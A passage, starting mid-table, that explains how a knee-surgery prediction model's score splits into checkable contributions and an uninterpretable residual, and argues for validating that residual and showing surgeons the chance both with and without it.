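|---|---|---|
| Ten established findings | +0.9 | Any radiologist |
| Bone texture | +0.6 | Anyone who has learned the description |
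| Look of the whole joint | +0.4 | Someone trained on examples |
| Residual, including the brightness relation | +0.5 | Nobody |

The total is +0.4, which gives a 60% chance that the patient will need a new knee. A student who has read the page on bone texture might notice that the model has mistaken a blurred image for the texture. Setting that contribution to zero lowers the chance to 45%. An experienced radiologist might instead say that the joint looks healthy. If that judgment changes the contribution of the joint's appearance from +0.4 to −0.4, the chance falls to 40%. A colleague who wants to challenge this correction will have to look at the knee too, because there is no written rule to check it against.

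Nobody can make a similar correction to the residual. It supplies 0.5 of the 2.4 points in the table, or 21%. Without it, the total would be −0.1 and the chance 48%, although retraining the model without a residual would also change the other weights somewhat. If the hospital refers patients for surgery when the chance is above 50%, the residual determines whether this patient is referred. The hospital should use the residual only if it has improved predictions for earlier patients, preferably at more than one hospital. Even then, the surgeon should see the chance both with and without it, and could examine the knee again before deciding.
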